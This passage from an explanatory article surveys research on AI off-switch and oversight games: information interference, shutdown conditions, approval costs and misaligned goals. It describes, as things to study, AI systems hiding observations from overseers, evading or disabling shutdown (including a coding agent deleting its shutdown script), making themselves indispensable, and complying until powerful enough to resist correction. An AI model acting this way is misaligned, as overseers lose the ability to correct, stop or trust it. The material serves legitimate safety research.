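| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

At first she can see only the first digit of her version number. If that digit is 1, the code is harmful on average whatever its type, so she refuses. If it is 2, she agrees. The assistant does best by always waiting, which gives an average of (3 + 3)/6, or 1.

Now she learns the full version number. If the assistant still always waits, she refuses on 1.0 and agrees on 1.1 and 2.0, and the average rises to 7/6. But code A now has the same problem as legacy code, because she blocks it on 1.0, where it would help, and allows it on 1.1, where it does harm. If the assistant runs code A without asking, it gains the extra point on 1.0 and loses nothing elsewhere, which raises the average to 8/6, or 4/3. The assistant then waits in half the cases instead of all of them.

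Giving the machine less information can also make it less useful and less likely to ask before acting. In another example, an assistant can either try to fix the bugs in a person's program or wait and ask the person. When it can tell whether there are few, some or many bugs, it waits unless there are many, and the average payoff is 11/6. When it can't tell "some" from "many", it waits only if there are few, and the average payoff falls to 5/3.

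Garber and colleagues also say that a machine can wait less when it has a small communication channel. In their example, the machine sees one of three conditions. It always waits if it can't send messages, and it can always wait if it has a different message for each condition. With only two messages, their machine waits in two conditions, sending a different message in each, and acts alone in the third. This earns 39/4 on average. However, the machine earns the same average if it always waits and uses its messages to separate the first condition from the other two. The example is therefore a tie and doesn't quite prove the claim. The claim is still correct, because raising one of the payoffs by half makes acting alone in the third condition the better choice.

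None of this lowers the person's average payoff, because extra information or communication never does so if both sides play as well as possible. The danger is that the payoffs may leave out something she cares about. When the assistant runs code A without asking, she loses the chance to object for a reason the payoffs don't include. The examples are also constructed, and Garber and colleagues leave open how often such cases arise in practice.

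### Controlling what the person sees

A machine can influence whether a person switches it off by changing what she observes. In *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024) asked whether an assistant that fully shares a person's goals would ever do this. They define an action as interference if another action would have the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but give the person more information. They found three reasons why an ideal assistant might interfere.

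The first is to send a message. Suppose an assistant detects a fire in the cellar and cannot speak but can blank the kitchen thermometer. If the owner understands that a blank screen means fire, blanking it destroys a temperature reading but tells her something more important. Witsenhausen's first controller likewise used an action as a signal. This is consistent with the rule that free information never hurts a decision, because the blank screen is informative to someone who knows when the assistant would blank it. Emmons and colleagues prove that the pair can always do as well as possible without interference, if one judges interference by the assistant's whole policy rather than by each action.

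The second reason to hide information is to learn what the person wants. A traveller who sees the prices of two flights might always book the cheaper one, so her choices wouldn't show whether she prefers to fly in the morning. If an assistant hid the prices once, she may pay more for that flight, but the assistant could learn her preference and use it for years. This incentive disappears if she can tell the assistant her preferences.

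The third reason is that people make mistakes. If someone chooses badly when she has all the details, the assistant may leave some out to make the choice easier. Garber and colleagues similarly found that a person who doesn't consider why the machine is asking her can end up worse off with more information, so a machine acting in her interest might give her less.

If the person knows the assistant's policy, interference makes her less certain but leaves her probabilities accurate. Overseers of real AI systems, however, don't know the system's policy and can't easily tell a helpful omission from a harmful one. In an experimental model, Emmons and colleagues also found that the incentive to interfere grew with the amount of private information the assistant had. Giving assistants a proper way to report what they know would weaken at least the first incentive.

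### Shutting down properly

Obeying the switch is only part of what an overseer needs. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, use the example of a chatbot trained to keep people talking for as long as possible. When a user tells it to stop, it might close the window and open a new one. It might also steer the conversation so that the user never tells it to stop. They set three conditions:

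- Obedience. When the person asks the machine to shut down, it does so completely, including any other programs it has started.
- Vigilance. The person asks for shutdown whenever, given what she can observe, letting the machine continue would be worse for her than stopping it.
- Caution. On average, shutting the machine down would not leave her worse off than some neutral level.

The third condition prevents the machine from making itself indispensable. A system that took over a hospital's only set of patient records could obey every command and still avoid being shut down, because switching it off would do too much harm.

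Together, the three conditions guarantee that the machine does the person no harm on average. She asks the machine to stop whenever stopping is better, and it does. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good as stopping. She therefore does at least as well as she would if the machine always shut down, and the caution condition ensures that always shutting down would be acceptable.

A vigilant but badly informed overseer can stay safe by stopping everything, but then the machine is no use to her. In the earlier example, the action is worth either +4 or −6. If she can't tell which, it is worth −1 on average, so she must refuse it every time and gets nothing. If she can tell, she allows it only when it is worth +4 and gets 2 on average.

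The guarantee still allows abuse. Carey and Everitt note that a machine could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, as long as the total effect was good. Someone must also supervise the machine constantly. Whether it meets the conditions depends on who that person is, so a system that is safe with an expert may not be safe with a beginner.

### When asking has a price

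In the basic game, asking takes none of the person's time. If each question does take time, the machine that is 90 per cent sure of the +4 should stop asking an infallible person once the time lost per question is worth more than 0.6. At 99 per cent, the limit is 0.06. An agent that asks for approval hundreds of times a day could easily exceed it.

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) models a machine and a person who each have private information, with separate costs for asking and for overseeing. In one case, the machine should ask only about proposals that look doubtful, so that being asked alerts the person. If it asked about everything, the person could not tell doubtful proposals from good ones and might shut down some of the good ones. This is a reason to limit approval requests even when an overseer has time to answer them all, but it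 works only if the machine can recognise doubtful proposals.

### When the game goes on

The basic game also ends after one decision. Over a longer period, a machine can learn about the person in other ways. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that it might disable its switch, gather the information, and decide for itself. Suppose the machine in the +4 or −6 case could find the answer in the person's old emails. Reading them and acting alone would yield 2 on average, compared with 1.5 for waiting for a person who errs one time in ten. The switch protects the person most reliably when the machine can learn something it needs to know only from her.

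*The Oversight Game* (2025) lets the machine choose at every step whether to act or ask, and includes the off-switch game as a special case. In that case, the machine asks because of the rewards it has learned, not because it is unsure what the person wants. This is closer to how developers train models, but it makes the machine's willingness to ask only as reliable as the rewards.

A machine could also comply with the switch at every step while slowly weakening it. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) therefore includes a limit on the gradual loss of oversight in its definition of corrigibility over many steps. The definition also restricts the machine's ability to create other agents, so that they too accept correction.

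### When the goals differ

The most important assumption is that both sides want the same thing. Suppose a machine gets +4 from an action, whatever the action does to the person. If she allows the action half the time, waiting for her decision gives the machine 2 on average, and bypassing her gives it 4. Her decision still shows whether the action is good for her, but the machine has no use for that information. *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes the same point about any agent that treats its goal as settled, since a human override can only interfere with that goal.

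Doubt about its goal won't lead a machine to accept being switched off if it has no doubt about the part that is wrong. Soares and colleagues imagine a machine that must maximise people's inner satisfaction and is unsure what satisfies them. It would try to learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people, because it is certain of the mistaken rule its programmers gave it.

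The off-switch game has a numerical version of this problem. Suppose the machine is sure that an action is worth either +1 or +4 to the person, when it is really worth −6. Acting seems to be worth 2.5 on average. Waiting for her decision seems to be worth 2.25 if she errs one time in ten, because the machine thinks she can only block something good. She knows the action would harm her, but the machine has already ruled that out, so if she reaches for the switch, it will conclude that she is making a mistake.

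Soares and colleagues warn that a machine whose goals differ from its programmers' could behave as they wish until it is powerful enough to avoid correction. Until then, its record of accepting shutdown would look the same as that of a machine that values the person's judgement.

Failure to shut down in a test is also ambiguous. Suppose a developer tells a coding agent to finish ten tasks, warns it that a script will shut it down after the fifth, and finds that it has deleted the script. The agent may be protecting itself, or it may have taken "finish ten tasks" as the more important instruction. The developer could rerun the test and state clearly that shutdown comes first. If the agent then leaves the script alone, confusion about the instructions is the more likely explanation, unless the agent could also tell from the new wording that this was a test.
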